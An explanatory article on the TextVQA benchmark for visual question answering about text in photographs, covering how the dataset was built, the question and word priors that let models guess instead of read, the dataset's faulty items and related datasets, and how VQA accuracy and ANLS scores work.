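# TextVQA: how visual question answering tests reading, and whether models read the text in images

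## What TextVQA is and the ideas needed to follow it

TextVQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare computer systems. The questions are about photographs, and the main instruction to the question writers was that answering should require reading text in the picture. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, with 45,336 questions, because the question-answering systems of the time failed badly on questions that required reading.

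One photograph in TextVQA shows an aeroplane, and the question is "What does it say near the star on the tail of the plane?" The answer is "jet". A sighted person finds the tail, then the star, and reads the word beside it. Getting a machine to do this draws on several fields that developed separately, each with its own vocabulary.

TextVQA is a form of visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) traces VQA to around 2010, when phone services first let blind people photograph something, ask about it and get an answer from a person elsewhere. AI researchers began working on it seriously in 2015, with a large public dataset and a contest for programs.

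The word on the tail is scene text, meaning text in a photograph of the world, such as the writing on signs, labels, jerseys and number plates. Scene text is harder for a machine to read than a scanned page, because its shape, font, colour and position vary, and the light and focus are often poor. In another TextVQA photograph, the brand name that answers the question runs sideways along some crayons.

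Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the text in an image into machine-readable characters. Even a perfect OCR system would return "jet" along with every other word on the plane, without indicating which one answers the question. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010), a paper on a phone service for blind people, makes the same point with a menu. An OCR program can read the whole menu aloud, but a user can't ask it for the price of the cheapest salad.

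A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Most current ones share a simple design, which Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, set out in three parts. A visual encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), each covering a small patch of it. These are the visual tokens, V. A projector converts them into a form that a language model accepts. The language model then receives the visual tokens and the question, which has itself become a sequence of text tokens, T, and it writes the answer one token at a time. At step i it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

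p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the next token, and the terms after the bar are the picture, the question and the tokens the model has already written. The program picks a token (often the most probable one), adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The formula doesn't fix how much each of the three inputs affects the probability, so a model can in principle produce a fluent answer while giving the picture, V, very little weight.

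### Why researchers made the benchmark

Singh and colleagues began their case for TextVQA with blind users. They wrote that up to 21% of the questions blind people asked in the VizWiz study involved reading text. VizWiz was an iPhone application that let a user take a picture, speak a question and hear answers from paid workers on the web. In a small study, Bigham and colleagues gave it to 11 blind people for a week and collected 82 questions. Twelve were requests to read text, and five asked for a number or the value of a banknote. Those 17 questions are about 21% of the total, which is presumably the source of the figure. The two questions that the TextVQA paper quotes, about the temperature of an oven and the denomination of a bill, both come from that week.

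Larger studies have had similar results, though the share of reading questions depends a good deal on what one counts. In the first year after VizWiz was released to the public, 5,329 people used it to ask 40,748 questions. Brady, Morris and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People*, sorted a random 1,000 of them by hand and classed 17% as requests to read something, against 41% that asked what an object was and 24% that asked for a description. Among the 25 most active users, reading questions rose from 4% of a sample from their first week to 46% of a sample from their most recent week. Each sample had only five questions per person, so these figures are rough, but the change is large.

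Zeng and colleagues found a much higher share. They showed crowd workers each question with its photograph and answers, and asked which skills a person would need at any point in answering it. Text recognition was needed for 45.33% of 22,204 answerable VizWiz questions. Most of the difference from the earlier studies probably comes from the method. If someone photographs a tin and asks what it is, a study that sorts questions by purpose would count this as object identification, even though the answerer reads "chickpeas" on the label. By Zeng's measure, the 21% in the TextVQA paper underestimates how often blind users need a system that reads.

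The datasets used to train and test VQA systems contained few such questions. The most popular was VQA 2.0. Its photographs came from an object recognition collection built around 80 kinds of everyday object, and its questions came from sighted workers who were trying to stump an imaginary smart robot. Zeng and colleagues found that 5.72% of the VQA 2.0 questions they sampled required text recognition. Even those covered a narrow range, with the word "time" in 21% of them and "clock" in 13%. This measurement was published a year after TextVQA and supports what its creators had said about the data.

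One dataset already had the right kind of question. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented 31,173 questions from users of the VizWiz application, each with ten answers from crowd workers. Singh and colleagues judged the dataset's effective size too small because 58% of the questions were "unanswerable".

That figure does not match the dataset's own paper. Gurari and colleagues report that 28.63% of the questions are unanswerable, meaning that at least half of a question's ten answers were "unanswerable". Their paper does include the figure 58.91%, but as the share of questions whose answers are "other" (not yes or no, a number, or "unanswerable"), so the wrong number seems to have been carried over. The correction weakens the argument for a new dataset but does not remove it. If about 22,000 VizWiz questions are answerable and about 45% of those need text recognition,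 roughly 10,000 are left, less than a quarter of the number in TextVQA. Many of the photographs are also poor, because the people who took them could not check them. For 28% of the images, at least two workers gave the answer "unsuitable image".

TextVQA reached its size by having sighted workers write questions while looking at the pictures. It tests an ability that blind people need, but they did not take its photographs or ask its questions.

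### The five abilities

What does a system have to be able to do to get from the plane photograph to "jet"? Singh and colleagues listed five abilities.

1. Noticing that the question is about text. In the plane question the cue is the pattern "What … say?", where a question about the plane's colour would call for no reading at all.
2. Finding the text, that is, picking out the regions of the image that contain writing.
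3. Turning it into symbols. The system has to convert the pixels of a region into characters such as "15:20", or into a numerical representation of what the word means.
4. Relating it to the scene. "Near the star on the tail" is a spatial description, and the system has to match it to one region and disregard writing elsewhere on the aircraft.
5. Deciding whether to copy the text or infer from it. To say what temperature an oven is set to, it is enough to repeat the display. To say which team is winning, a system has to read the score and then work out something that the scoreboard does not spell out.

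The last ability was needed because VQA systems in 2019 chose each answer from a fixed list of common ones, whereas a vision-language model writes its answers freely. A system could be right only if the correct answer was on its list. That is tolerable for colours and for "yes" or "no", but not for a number plate such as "cu58 ckk", the answer to one TextVQA question. A system therefore needed a way to copy text directly from the image and a way to decide when to do so. By the paper's account, "jet" does not need to be copied, because it is on the list and the text on the tail helps the system choose it.

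Most VQA systems at the time were single neural networks without specialised parts, trained only on whether the final answer was right. Singh and colleagues thought it "hopelessly implausible" that all five abilities on their list would emerge from that signal alone, so they built an OCR system into their own model. Other researchers later tested that judgement by training vision-language models that receive only the pixels and the question.

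### Does a correct answer show that the model read?

A benchmark score, like the training signal, depends only on the final answer. A system that carries out all five steps and writes "jet" gets the same credit as one that writes "jet" for some other reason. TextVQA's questions were designed so that a person would have to read the text in the image to answer them, but that doesn't mean a machine has to. A good score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model read the text or guessed.

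Guessing can take two quite different forms. The literature often calls both of them "language priors", which makes them easy to confuse.

The question prior is a model's tendency to answer from the wording of the question without using the image. Singh and colleagues noticed that their own model often answered questions about cities with "new york", including for a picture where the right answer was San Francisco. When one answer is common for a certain kind of question, a model reduces its errors in training by learning to give that answer, even if it learns nothing about the images.

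VQA researchers knew about this problem before TextVQA. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes models that relied on such regularities so heavily that they ignored the image. It re-split the existing data so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, and a habit learned in training no longer helps. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), the paper behind VQA 2.0, had earlier paired each question with two similar images that have different answers, so that a model using only the question can be right about only one of them.

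A word prior is a model's tendency to output a familiar or expected word instead of the characters shown. Liu and colleagues edited a picture of a "MOTEL" sign to read "MMOTEL", and the models they tried still answered "MOTEL". They call this kind of error semantic hallucination and suggest that it comes from the language model, whose training text consists mostly of meaningful words. In the formula above, the expected word is so much more probable than the misspelt one that the visual tokens for the extra letter do not change the answer.

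A model can answer "new york" without seeing the photograph, but to answer "MOTEL" it has to find the sign and recognise most of its letters, even though it gets the last detail wrong. Asking the questions without the images therefore measures the question prior but not the word prior. To detect the word prior, researchers have to change the letters in the image and see whether the answer changes with them. Ordinary test photographs don't reveal either habit well, because both often give the right answer. Some city questions really are about New York, and most motel signs are spelt correctly.

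Using word knowledge can be part of reading. One TextVQA question asks which processor brand appears at the top left of a picture, where part of the word "intel" is hidden. A person who knows the brand can fill in the missing letters, and most of us would still say they had read the label. The word prior helps a model in the same way when letters are blurred or covered. It becomes a fault when the characters are clearly visible and the model still outputs the expected word, as happened with "MMOTEL".

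## How the dataset was built and which questions need reading

How often a model can guess correctly depends on the benchmark's photographs and questions. Singh and colleagues used an OCR system to help choose the photographs, then paid online workers to check them, write questions about them and answer the questions.

### Choosing the photographs

The photographs come from version 3 of Open Images, a public collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its pictures carry category labels such as "billboard", "traffic sign" and "whiteboard", and some categories contain much more writing than others. To find those categories automatically, the researchers took 100 random images from each one (or all of them, if a category had fewer) and ran Rosetta, an OCR system, on the sample. They then worked out b, the average number of text boxes that Rosetta found per image in a category,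 and normalised these averages to get sampling weights. The weight of category c is

w(c) = b(c) / Σₖ b(k)

where the sum runs over all categories. The sampling therefore draws four times as heavily on a category that averages eight boxes per image as on one that averages two.

Because the weights apply to categories and not to single images, a photograph could enter the dataset even if Rosetta found no text in it. This happened with about 1,500 images, and the researchers confirmed by hand that they do contain text. Including such images makes the dataset a better test of reading, since a filter that kept only images with detected text would have excluded writing that the OCR system of the day could not handle. The description on Hugging Face's *TextVQA* page, where anyone can download the data, gives version 4 of Open Images as the source and mentions such a filter, which is hard to reconcile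 with the 1,500 images.

In the first stage of paid work, annotators checked the sampling by answering "yes" or "no" to whether each image contained text. After the researchers removed the images without text and the work of unreliable annotators, 28,408 images remained.

### Writing the questions and the answers

In the second stage, workers wrote a question about each image. The answer had to depend on reading the text, and the instructions allowed questions whose answers a person would have to infer or paraphrase. For many images, the researchers then showed a worker the first question and asked for a second one that required reasoning about the text and had a different answer. The dataset has 45,336 questions, about 1.6 per image.

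In the third stage, ten workers answered each question. A worker who saw something wrong could choose one of four flags instead:

1. The image contains no text.
2. This is not a question.
3. Answering does not require reading any text in the image.
4. The question is unanswerable, for example because it asks for speculation about what the text means.

The researchers dropped a question if a majority of workers flagged it. They also mixed in their own questions, with known answers, to catch careless workers.

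The third flag is the only direct check that a question requires reading, and it is fairly weak because it needs a majority, so a question stays even if four workers out of ten think it needs no reading. *CHIRP* (Roger, Humane and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating vision-language models, gives an example that got through: "Does the parking has more space?" The recorded answers include "yes", "unanswerable" and the text of the third flag, so the minority's objections remain in the data as answers.

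The researchers divided the questions into a training set of 34,602, a validation set of 5,000 (for checking a model during development) and a test set of 5,734. The training and validation questions come from the training portion of Open Images and were split at random, with no image appearing in both sets. The test questions come from its test portion. The training and validation answers are public, but the organisers withhold the test answers, so researchers upload their model's answers to a server to get a score.

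The training, validation and test sets came from the same collection process, so a habit that helps a model in training should also help it on the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* re-split an earlier dataset to prevent this, but TextVQA has no such re-split.

### What the questions and answers look like

Singh and colleagues count 37,912 distinct questions, 83.6% of the total. Questions average 7.18 words, compared with 6.29 in VQA 2.0 and 6.68 in VizWiz, and the shortest has three. Singh and colleagues suggest that workers often wrote longer questions to make clear which text they meant. Most questions have a similar form, though. Tanaka, Nishida and Yoshida (2021), in *VisualMRC*, a paper on a later dataset of web pages, found that 78.2% of TextVQA questions begin with "what". Common questions include "what time is it", "who is the author" and "what is the brand".

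Answers average 1.58 words. The most common answer, "yes", is the majority answer for only 4.71% of questions, and "yes" and "no" together account for 5.55%. Brand names, cities, people's names and times make up much of the rest.

All ten workers gave the same answer to only 22.8% of questions, while at least three agreed on 97.9%. The question in the sample entry on Hugging Face is "who is this copyrighted by?" Eight workers wrote "simon clancy", one wrote "simon ciancy", and one wrote "the brand is bayard", which looks like the answer to a different question. A single typing error can break unanimity, so the low first figure doesn't mean that most questions are ambiguous. The scoring rule tolerates such errors because it gives full credit when three of the ten answers match.

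Some of the paper's statistics do not agree with each other:

- The text gives 37,912 distinct questions, but a figure caption gives 23,184. Tanaka and colleagues counted 36,593, so the larger number is probably about right.
- The text gives 26,263 distinct majority answers and calls this 49.2%, but 26,263 is about 58% of 45,336. The two figures would fit a total of about 53,400 questions, so one of them may date from before the researchers removed the flagged questions, though this is a guess. Tanaka and colleagues got 51.74% on the training and validation sets, which is nearer to the percentage than to the count.
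- A caption puts the average number of OCR tokens per image at 3.14, although the text describes a peak between four and five, and few images have none. The count by Tanaka and colleagues is 12.17.

Singh and colleagues left all of these errors in the published conference version. The recount is also inconsistent, since its table lists 45,536 questions but its percentage of distinct questions only works out with 45,336. These errors don't affect benchmark scores, but they are a reason to treat quoted figures for the variety of TextVQA's answers as approximate.

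### What "requires reading" covers

The instruction to question writers doesn't specify what a question may require besides reading. One way to sort the questions is by whether a person could answer them from a list of all the words in the photograph, without seeing the photograph.

Some TextVQA questions can be answered from a list of the words in the photograph, without seeing the photograph itself. For example, one photograph contains the words "cu58 ckk" and "western power distribution", and the question is "what is the license number?" Anyone who knows what a number plate looks like can pick the right item from the list.

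Other questions need both the text and the scene. For "What number is on the middle bike?", a person given only the text would have several numbers and no way to tell which bike each one was on. The question about the word near the star on the aeroplane's tail is similar.

Some questions also require world knowledge, which can accompany either of the other requirements. One question asks for "the name of the bose speaker style in these boxes", and the words on the boxes include "bose" and "freestyle". A person has to know that Bose is the manufacturer to see that "freestyle" is the answer. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, which introduced a similar dataset called ST-VQA, that even a plain question about a brand, a website or a bus number assumes the reader knows what such a thing looks like. By that standard, nearly every question needs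 world knowledge, so it seems better to treat it as a matter of degree.

Sorting the questions properly requires looking at the photographs, because a question's wording doesn't show whether it needs only the text or the scene as well. "What is the license plate number?" needs only the text if the photograph shows one car, but if there are two, it also needs the scene and is probably ambiguous.

A few questions hardly require reading. *Structured Multimodal Attentions for TextVQA* (2020) includes the validation question "is this a modern picture?" among its examples. The frequent question "what time is it" requires reading if the clock is digital, but if the clock has hands, their angles are enough, even on a dial with no numerals. An object's appearance can also reveal its text. Most people know the word on a red octagonal road sign even when they are too far away to make out the letters.

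A question can require reading even when its answer can't be copied from the image. Biten and colleagues, citing a 2019 presentation of the TextVQA challenge, report that 39% of the answers, about 18,000, contain none of the OCR tokens from their image. This could be because the question asks for an inference, or because the OCR system missed or misread the text. The 39% figure includes both cases, so it doesn't measure how many questions need reasoning.

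### Do the questions need looking as well as reading?

In *Making the V in Text-VQA Matter*, Hegde, Jahagirdar and Gangisetty (2023) argue that most TextVQA questions need only the text in the image and "little to no visual information". They think a model trained on such questions learns to neglect the rest of the image and fall back on common answers. For example, they write that the models always answer "STOP" to the question "What is written on the signboard?"

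A question that can be answered from the image's text alone cannot necessarily be guessed without reading that text. The number plate question needs nothing from the scene except its text, but no one could guess "cu58 ckk" from the wording of the question. A dataset could consist entirely of such questions and still be a strict test of reading. The "STOP" example concerns guessing from the question, and Hegde and colleagues do not count how often this happens. Singh and colleagues had reported that their own model did not seem to favour "stop" for red signs, but they too described examples rather than counting cases.

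Hegde and colleagues asked human volunteers to sort 100 random question-answer pairs by whether the answer depended on visual information, text or both. This is the right kind of evidence, but they report few details. They show the result in a bar chart that their text does not discuss, and they do not say how many volunteers took part or how often the volunteers agreed. It is also unclear whether the pairs came from TextVQA or from the larger mixed dataset described in the neighbouring charts. Even with these details, a sample of 100 would have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points either way.

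To address this, they built a "union" training set from TextVQA, ST-VQA and a general VQA dataset, taking from the last only questions whose images contain text. It has 97,578 question-answer pairs, 35.5% from TextVQA, 24.0% from ST-VQA and 40.5% from the general dataset. The general questions are mostly about objects, such as how many slices of pizza there are. The idea is that a model can't answer these by picking out words, so it learns to use the rest of the image.

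Hegde and colleagues tried this on two existing models that use OCR tokens, M4C and TAP, and scored them on the TextVQA test set. M4C scored 39.01% when trained on TextVQA and 39.16% when trained on the union set. TAP scored 49.71% after pre-training on TextVQA and 47.75% after pre-training on the union set and then training further on TextVQA. On 5,734 questions, M4C's gain equals about nine correct answers, which could be due to chance, and TAP's loss equals about 112.

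Hegde and colleagues read both results as a sign that the models now rely less on bias, but the scores do not establish this. A model that stops earning points by guessing common answers may score the same or lower even as its behaviour improves. This explanation is possible, and TextVQA's test set does share the patterns of its training set, as it requires. But it would fit a small rise, no change or a fall, so no result near the ones they got could have counted against it. They themselves write that they "cannot quantitatively display the reduction in bias".

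A simpler explanation is that the union set dilutes the relevant data. Under the paper's training schedule of 24,000 steps with 64 examples each, a model goes through the union set about 16 times. The same number of steps would cover TextVQA alone about 44 times. A model that gets less practice on the kind of question tested, and more on other kinds such as counting objects, might well do slightly worse for that reason alone.

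The remaining evidence is a set of examples with attention maps, which show the image regions a model weighted most. In one example, M4C trained on the union set correctly answers "What number is on the middle bike?" with 30, while M4C trained on TextVQA alone answers 598. The example illustrates the failure, but a few chosen cases can't show how common it is. The two models were also trained further and tested on KVQA, whose questions about people in photographs require outside knowledge. They reached 47.38% and 47.49%, below the 50.2% and 69.3% of the two earlier systems in the same table. The table doesn't include TAP pre-trained on TextVQA alone, so it doesn't show whether the union set helped.

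Hegde and colleagues could have tested their training more directly by enlarging the group of questions that volunteers marked as needing both text and scene, then comparing the models on it. If the union training works as they describe, it should raise scores on those questions, whatever happens to the overall average. Their claim that many TextVQA questions require little attention to the scene is plausible, but they haven't tested whether their training reduces bias.

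### Faulty questions and answers

Hegde and colleagues also show two questions with wrong reference answers. One asks "How many km's are on the sad sign?" The reference answer is "1,2,3", while their model answers 3. The other asks for the first letter on a woman's back, and the reference answer is the word "trinity". Their model answers "w", which they judge correct. A model that reads the text correctly loses credit on questions like these.

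Roger and colleagues tried to measure how common such faults are. They examined 100 random TextVQA questions and found five that either did not require reading or were too vague to have a clear answer. One of their examples is not a question at all but a row of times with a question mark at the end. They compute a 95% confidence interval with the usual approximation,

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of faulty questions in the sample and n its size. With p = 0.05 and n = 100 this gives 0.73% to 9.27%. The approximation is poor when p is close to zero, and the Wilson interval, which copes better with small shares, runs from about 2% to 11%. In either case the audit is too small to say much more than that a few per cent of the questions are bad. If the true share is 5%, the test set has nearly 290 of them.

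Roger and colleagues conclude that two leading models within 0.7 points of each other on TextVQA can count as equally good. This is sensible advice, but the audit doesn't fully support it. Both models face the same faulty questions, which change the gap between their scores only if the models lose different amounts of credit on them. The faults matter more for a single model's score, because even a perfect reader could not reach 100%.

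In other cases the reference answer is right but too narrow. *SceneGATE* (2022), a paper on another question-answering model, gives an example where the question is which national park a licence plate mentions. The model answered "yosemite national park", but the reference answer is "yosemite". Whether the longer answer earns any credit depends on how many of the ten workers wrote the full name.

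### Three related datasets

Other groups built datasets for the same purpose at about the same time, but with different ideas of what makes a good question. ST-VQA is the closest to TextVQA. *OCR-VQA* (Mishra, Shekhar and colleagues) is about book covers, and *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) is about scanned documents from the tobacco, food, drug, chemical and fossil fuel industries. ST-VQA and DocVQA use average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), a score that gives partial credit to an answer that differs from the reference by a few characters, and none if the difference amounts to half the answer or more.

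| Dataset | Images | Source of questions | Type of answer | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 28,408 photographs | 45,336, by crowd workers | Free, may be inferred; ten per question | VQA accuracy |
| ST-VQA | 23,038 photographs | 31,791, by crowd workers | Text from the image; one or two per question | ANLS |
| OCR-VQA | 207,572 book covers | 1,002,146, from templates, some reworded by people | Title, author, genre, year, edition, yes/no; from book records | Exact-match accuracy |
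| DocVQA | 12,767 document pages | 50,000, by remote workers | Copied word for word from the page | ANLS, with exact-match accuracy |

Biten and colleagues wanted ST-VQA questions to have one clear answer in the image. They used only images with at least two pieces of text, so that there was always something to choose between, and they did not allow yes/no questions. A second worker then answered each question without seeing the first worker's answer, and the researchers checked the question themselves if the two disagreed. To test the effect of not collecting ten answers per question, they collected ten for a sample of 1,000 questions. The majority agreed with the original answer 84.1% of the time, compared with the 80.3% they give for TextVQA. The stricter rules make ST-VQA less varied, since they exclude questions like "which team is winning?" whenever the winner's name isn't written in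 the picture. A small part of ST-VQA, 1,303 questions, uses photographs from VizWiz, which were taken by blind people.

OCR-VQA is by far the largest, but its size comes from applying a few question templates to many books. It also depends less on reading than its name suggests. *Multimodal grid features and cell pointers for Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Gómez, Biten and colleagues, 2020) reports that the answers to more than half of its questions don't appear as text in the image. About 40% are yes/no questions, such as whether a book is about cooking, and another 10% ask for the genre, which the cover picture may reveal.

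More recently, researchers have used models to write the questions. *Text-VQA Aug* (2025) describes a pipeline of models that produced about 72,000 question-answer pairs. The median question length is 14 words, around twice the TextVQA average. One question asks which company's logo is on the construction machine that is demolishing the building. Questions this specific probably leave less doubt about which text they mean, but answering them does not necessarily require understanding the scene. If the image has only one logo, a model can ignore the description of the machine.

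DocVQA's pages contain about 183 words on average, compared with about 12 in a TextVQA image, so finding the right text is a larger part of the task. During the checking stage, Mathew and colleagues had workers label each question with one or more of nine types, according to where the evidence for the answer was, such as a table, a form, running text, handwriting or the page layout. Researchers can therefore see which kinds of question a model fails on. TextVQA has no such labels, so anyone who wants to know how a model does on questions that depend on the scene has to sort them by hand.

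## How an answer is scored

A program scores a TextVQA answer by comparing it with the ten answers that workers gave to the same question. It does not use the photograph, so a model gets credit for matching the workers' words. A model that reads well usually matches them, but it can read a label correctly and get no credit because no worker phrased the answer the same way. It can also get some credit for making the same mistake as one of the workers.

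### VQA accuracy

TextVQA's scoring rule, VQA accuracy, comes from the earlier VQA datasets. Its simple form counts how many of the ten human answers are the same as the model's:

accuracy = min(matches / 3, 1)

An answer gets full credit if three or more workers gave it, 2/3 if two did, 1/3 if one did, and no credit if none did.

The official version adds a step. It leaves out one worker, applies the formula to the other nine, does the same for each of the ten workers in turn, and averages the results. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes this as a single formula. For one question and a model's answer a, it comes to

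score(a) = (1/10) × Σₖ min(nₖ(a) / 3, 1)

where k runs over the ten workers and nₖ(a) is the number of workers other than k who answered a. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the documentation for the scoring program, the averaging keeps machine scores consistent with human ones. A worker's answer has only nine others to match, so the model's answer also faces nine at a time.

This table shows how the ten workers might have answered for the photograph with the number plate "cu58 ckk". All the answers except the correct one are hypothetical.

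| Answer | Workers who gave it | Simple formula | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cu58 ckk | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| cu58ckk | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| cu58 cck | 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| ckk | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows how the official score works. In eight of the ten rounds, the program leaves out a worker who did not write "cu58 cck", so both matches remain and the formula gives 2/3. In the other two rounds, it leaves out one of the two workers who did, so one match remains and the formula gives 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. By the same reasoning, an answer that three workers gave scores 0.9, because it loses a third of the credit in three of the ten rounds. Full credit therefore takes four matches in the official version, although most descriptions of the rule give the number as three.

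In this example, a model that misreads the plate the same way two workers did scores 0.6, while a model that misreads it in a way no worker did scores 0. In the real data, a model that answered the copyright question with the stray answer "the brand is bayard" would score 0.3.

*Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field, had already criticised the rule because an answer given by even one worker earns at least a third of the credit, including when workers contradict each other with answers such as "left" and "right". In one earlier dataset, more than three workers answered "yes" and more than three answered "no" on over 13% of the yes/no questions, so either answer would get full credit. This problem is smaller in TextVQA, where few questions have yes/no answers.

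### What the program changes before comparing

Before it looks for matches, the program rewrites the model's answer and all ten human answers in a standard form. Facebook's *m4c evaluator*, code for computing the score without the official server, does it in roughly this order:

1. It puts everything in lower case and deletes commas and question marks.
2. It replaces most other punctuation, such as hyphens and slashes, with a space, or deletes it if it is next to a space. Apostrophes and colons stay, since a colon is often part of a time.
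3. It deletes full stops unless a digit follows.
4. It turns the number words from "zero" to "ten" into digits, and "none" into 0.
5. It deletes "a", "an" and "the".
6. It adds missing apostrophes, so that "dont" becomes "don't".

After these steps, "CU58-CKK" matches "cu58 ckk", but "cu58ckk" matches neither because no step removes a space inside an answer. Symbols such as "%" and "$" also stay, so "12%" and "12 percent" count as different answers.

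The code changes some short text in odd ways. "1, 2, 3" becomes "1 2 3", but "1,2,3" becomes "123". If the answer to a question is the letter "A", the code deletes it as an article, and a model that writes nothing gets full credit. "A-2", which appears in one TextVQA photograph, becomes "2", so a model can miss the letter without losing credit.

Such cases are probably too rare to change the total score much. When the organisers of the VQA Challenge 2021 fixed a bug that made their script process human and model answers inconsistently, they expected scores to change by about 0.1%.

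### What the human score means

Singh and colleagues report a human score of 85.01% on the validation set and 86.79% on the test set. Later papers often use these figures as the level a model has to pass. Singh and colleagues do not explain the calculation, but the usual method is to compare each worker's answer with the other nine and apply the simple formula. A worker who agrees with nobody gets 0, one who agrees with one other worker gets 1/3, and so on. The average estimates what an eleventh worker from the same group would score.

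In the number plate example, the four workers who wrote "cu58 ckk" would each get 1. The three who left out the space would each get 2/3, the two who misread the plate would each get 1/3, and the last worker would get 0. The human score on the question is 0.67, although seven of the ten workers read every character correctly. A model that answers "cu58 ckk" gets 1.0.

A model can therefore beat the human score by choosing the most common wording. At least three workers agree on the most common answer for 97.9% of questions, and on those questions it earns at least 0.9. That includes the 22.8% of questions where all ten workers agree and it earns 1.0. On the remaining 2.1%, it earns between 0.3 and 0.6. A model that always gave the most common answer would therefore score between about 91% and 99.2%.

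The training set is large enough for a model to learn the common wording, for example that workers tend to write "yosemite" and not "yosemite national park". The workers, by contrast, had to answer without seeing what others had written. The human score also reflects typing errors, careless answers and cases where a minority flagged the question as faulty.

A model that scores 88% has matched the workers' wording better than a typical worker did, but it doesn't necessarily read better than a person. A model that scores 80% may read as well as the workers but phrase its answers differently.

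### Partial credit for a misspelt answer

VQA accuracy penalizes a wrong letter as much as a wrong word. One TextVQA question asks for the brand of some crayons, and the answer is "crayola". A model that answers "crayol" gets 0, unless one of the ten workers also wrote "crayol".

Biten and colleagues wanted ST-VQA to give credit to a system that picks the right text and misreads a character or two, so they introduced ANLS. It is based on the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two strings, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives the normalised distance NL, which lies between 0 and 1. The score for a reference answer a and a model's answer o is

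s(a, o) = 1 − NL(a, o) if NL(a, o) < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If a question has more than one reference answer, only the highest s counts. ANLS is the average of these scores over all questions. The answer "crayol" is one insertion away from "crayola", which has seven letters, so it scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

The cut-off exists because a system that gets half of the characters wrong has probably chosen the wrong piece of text, in which case any shared letters are a coincidence. An answer that is exactly half wrong gets 0 under the published formula but 0.5 from Facebook's code.

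The choice between exact matching and ANLS can change which system wins a contest. *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures for the same systems. In the hardest task, which gave systems no list of possible answers, VTA won with an ANLS of 0.282, against 0.256 for its nearest rival, QAQ. QAQ gave more answers that were exactly right, 19.19% against 18.13%, but VTA came first because it earned more partial credit.

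Partial credit is reasonable for a brand name, where a reader can usually tell what "crayol" should be. It is much less reasonable for a number plate, a price or a date. Under ANLS, "cu58 cck" scores 0.875 even though it is a different car's plate, and "2011" scores 0.75 when the sign reads "2019". ANLS also hides the word prior, since a model that answers "motel" for the "MMOTEL" sign gets 0.83. Exact matching gives that answer 0, so it is more useful for testing whether a model read the characters.

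### Long answers

Neither measure works well when a correct answer is inside a longer sentence. The table shows five possible answers to the crayon question, assuming that every reference answer is "crayola". The last column shows the results of a looser rule, used by some researchers, that accepts any reply containing the reference answer.

| Model's answer | VQA accuracy | ANLS | Contains the reference |
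|---|---|---|---|
| Crayola | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the Crayola | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| crayol | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| The brand is Crayola | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not Crayola | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

This hardly mattered for the list-based systems of 2019, but many vision-language models have learned to answer in full sentences, so researchers tell them to be brief. *Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a family of open models, ends its TextVQA prompt with an instruction to answer "using a single word or phrase". Its example prompt also includes a list of OCR tokens, so the score does not measure reading from the pixels alone. Developers can also train a model to use the short format. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes special tags for TextVQA and similar benchmarks, which the developers used in training and testing.

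A model's score depends partly on how well it follows the instruction. *Pixtral 12B* (2024) reports that even with an explicit prompt, many models lose credit for replies such as "The answer is 6" when the reference is "6". It also reports that some models' scores rose dramatically under progressively looser scoring rules, while Pixtral 12B's changed very little. The loosest rule accepts any reply that contains the reference, including "6000" for "6", and the paper presents it only as an upper bound.

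Answer format might explain an odd result in a 2025 table by Liu and colleagues. On the TextVQA validation set, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 71.0 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, scores 79.1. On a subset of OCR-VQA, the dataset about book covers, GPT-4o scores only 18.7 and the small model scores 70.2. About 40% of OCR-VQA's questions have yes/no answers. If the subset resembles the full dataset, guessing "yes" or "no" at random on those questions alone would earn about 20 points. GPT-4o is unlikely to read book covers that badly. More likely, the scoring rule rejected many of its correct answers because of their form. On AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about science diagrams, GPT-4o leads 85.9 to 78.1.

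This evidence is circumstantial, and the gap on TextVQA could have a different cause. Part of the gap may be real, since the small model also leads by three points on TextHalu-Bench, the paper's own benchmark. Someone could check by counting how many of GPT-4o's rejected answers contain a reference answer and reading a sample of them. Until then, the table is weak evidence that the small model reads better.

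### Letting another model judge

Another way to handle differences in wording is to ask a second language model whether the model's answer agrees with the reference answer. Tong and colleagues compared such a judge, GPT-3.5, with their usual fuzzy matching, a string comparison that tolerates extra phrases. Their 8B model (8 billion parameters) scored 71.7 on TextVQA with fuzzy matching and 69.2 with the judge. Their 13B model scored 75.6 with the judge, which they list as 2.8 points higher than with fuzzy matching. They concluded that fuzzy matching is reliable.

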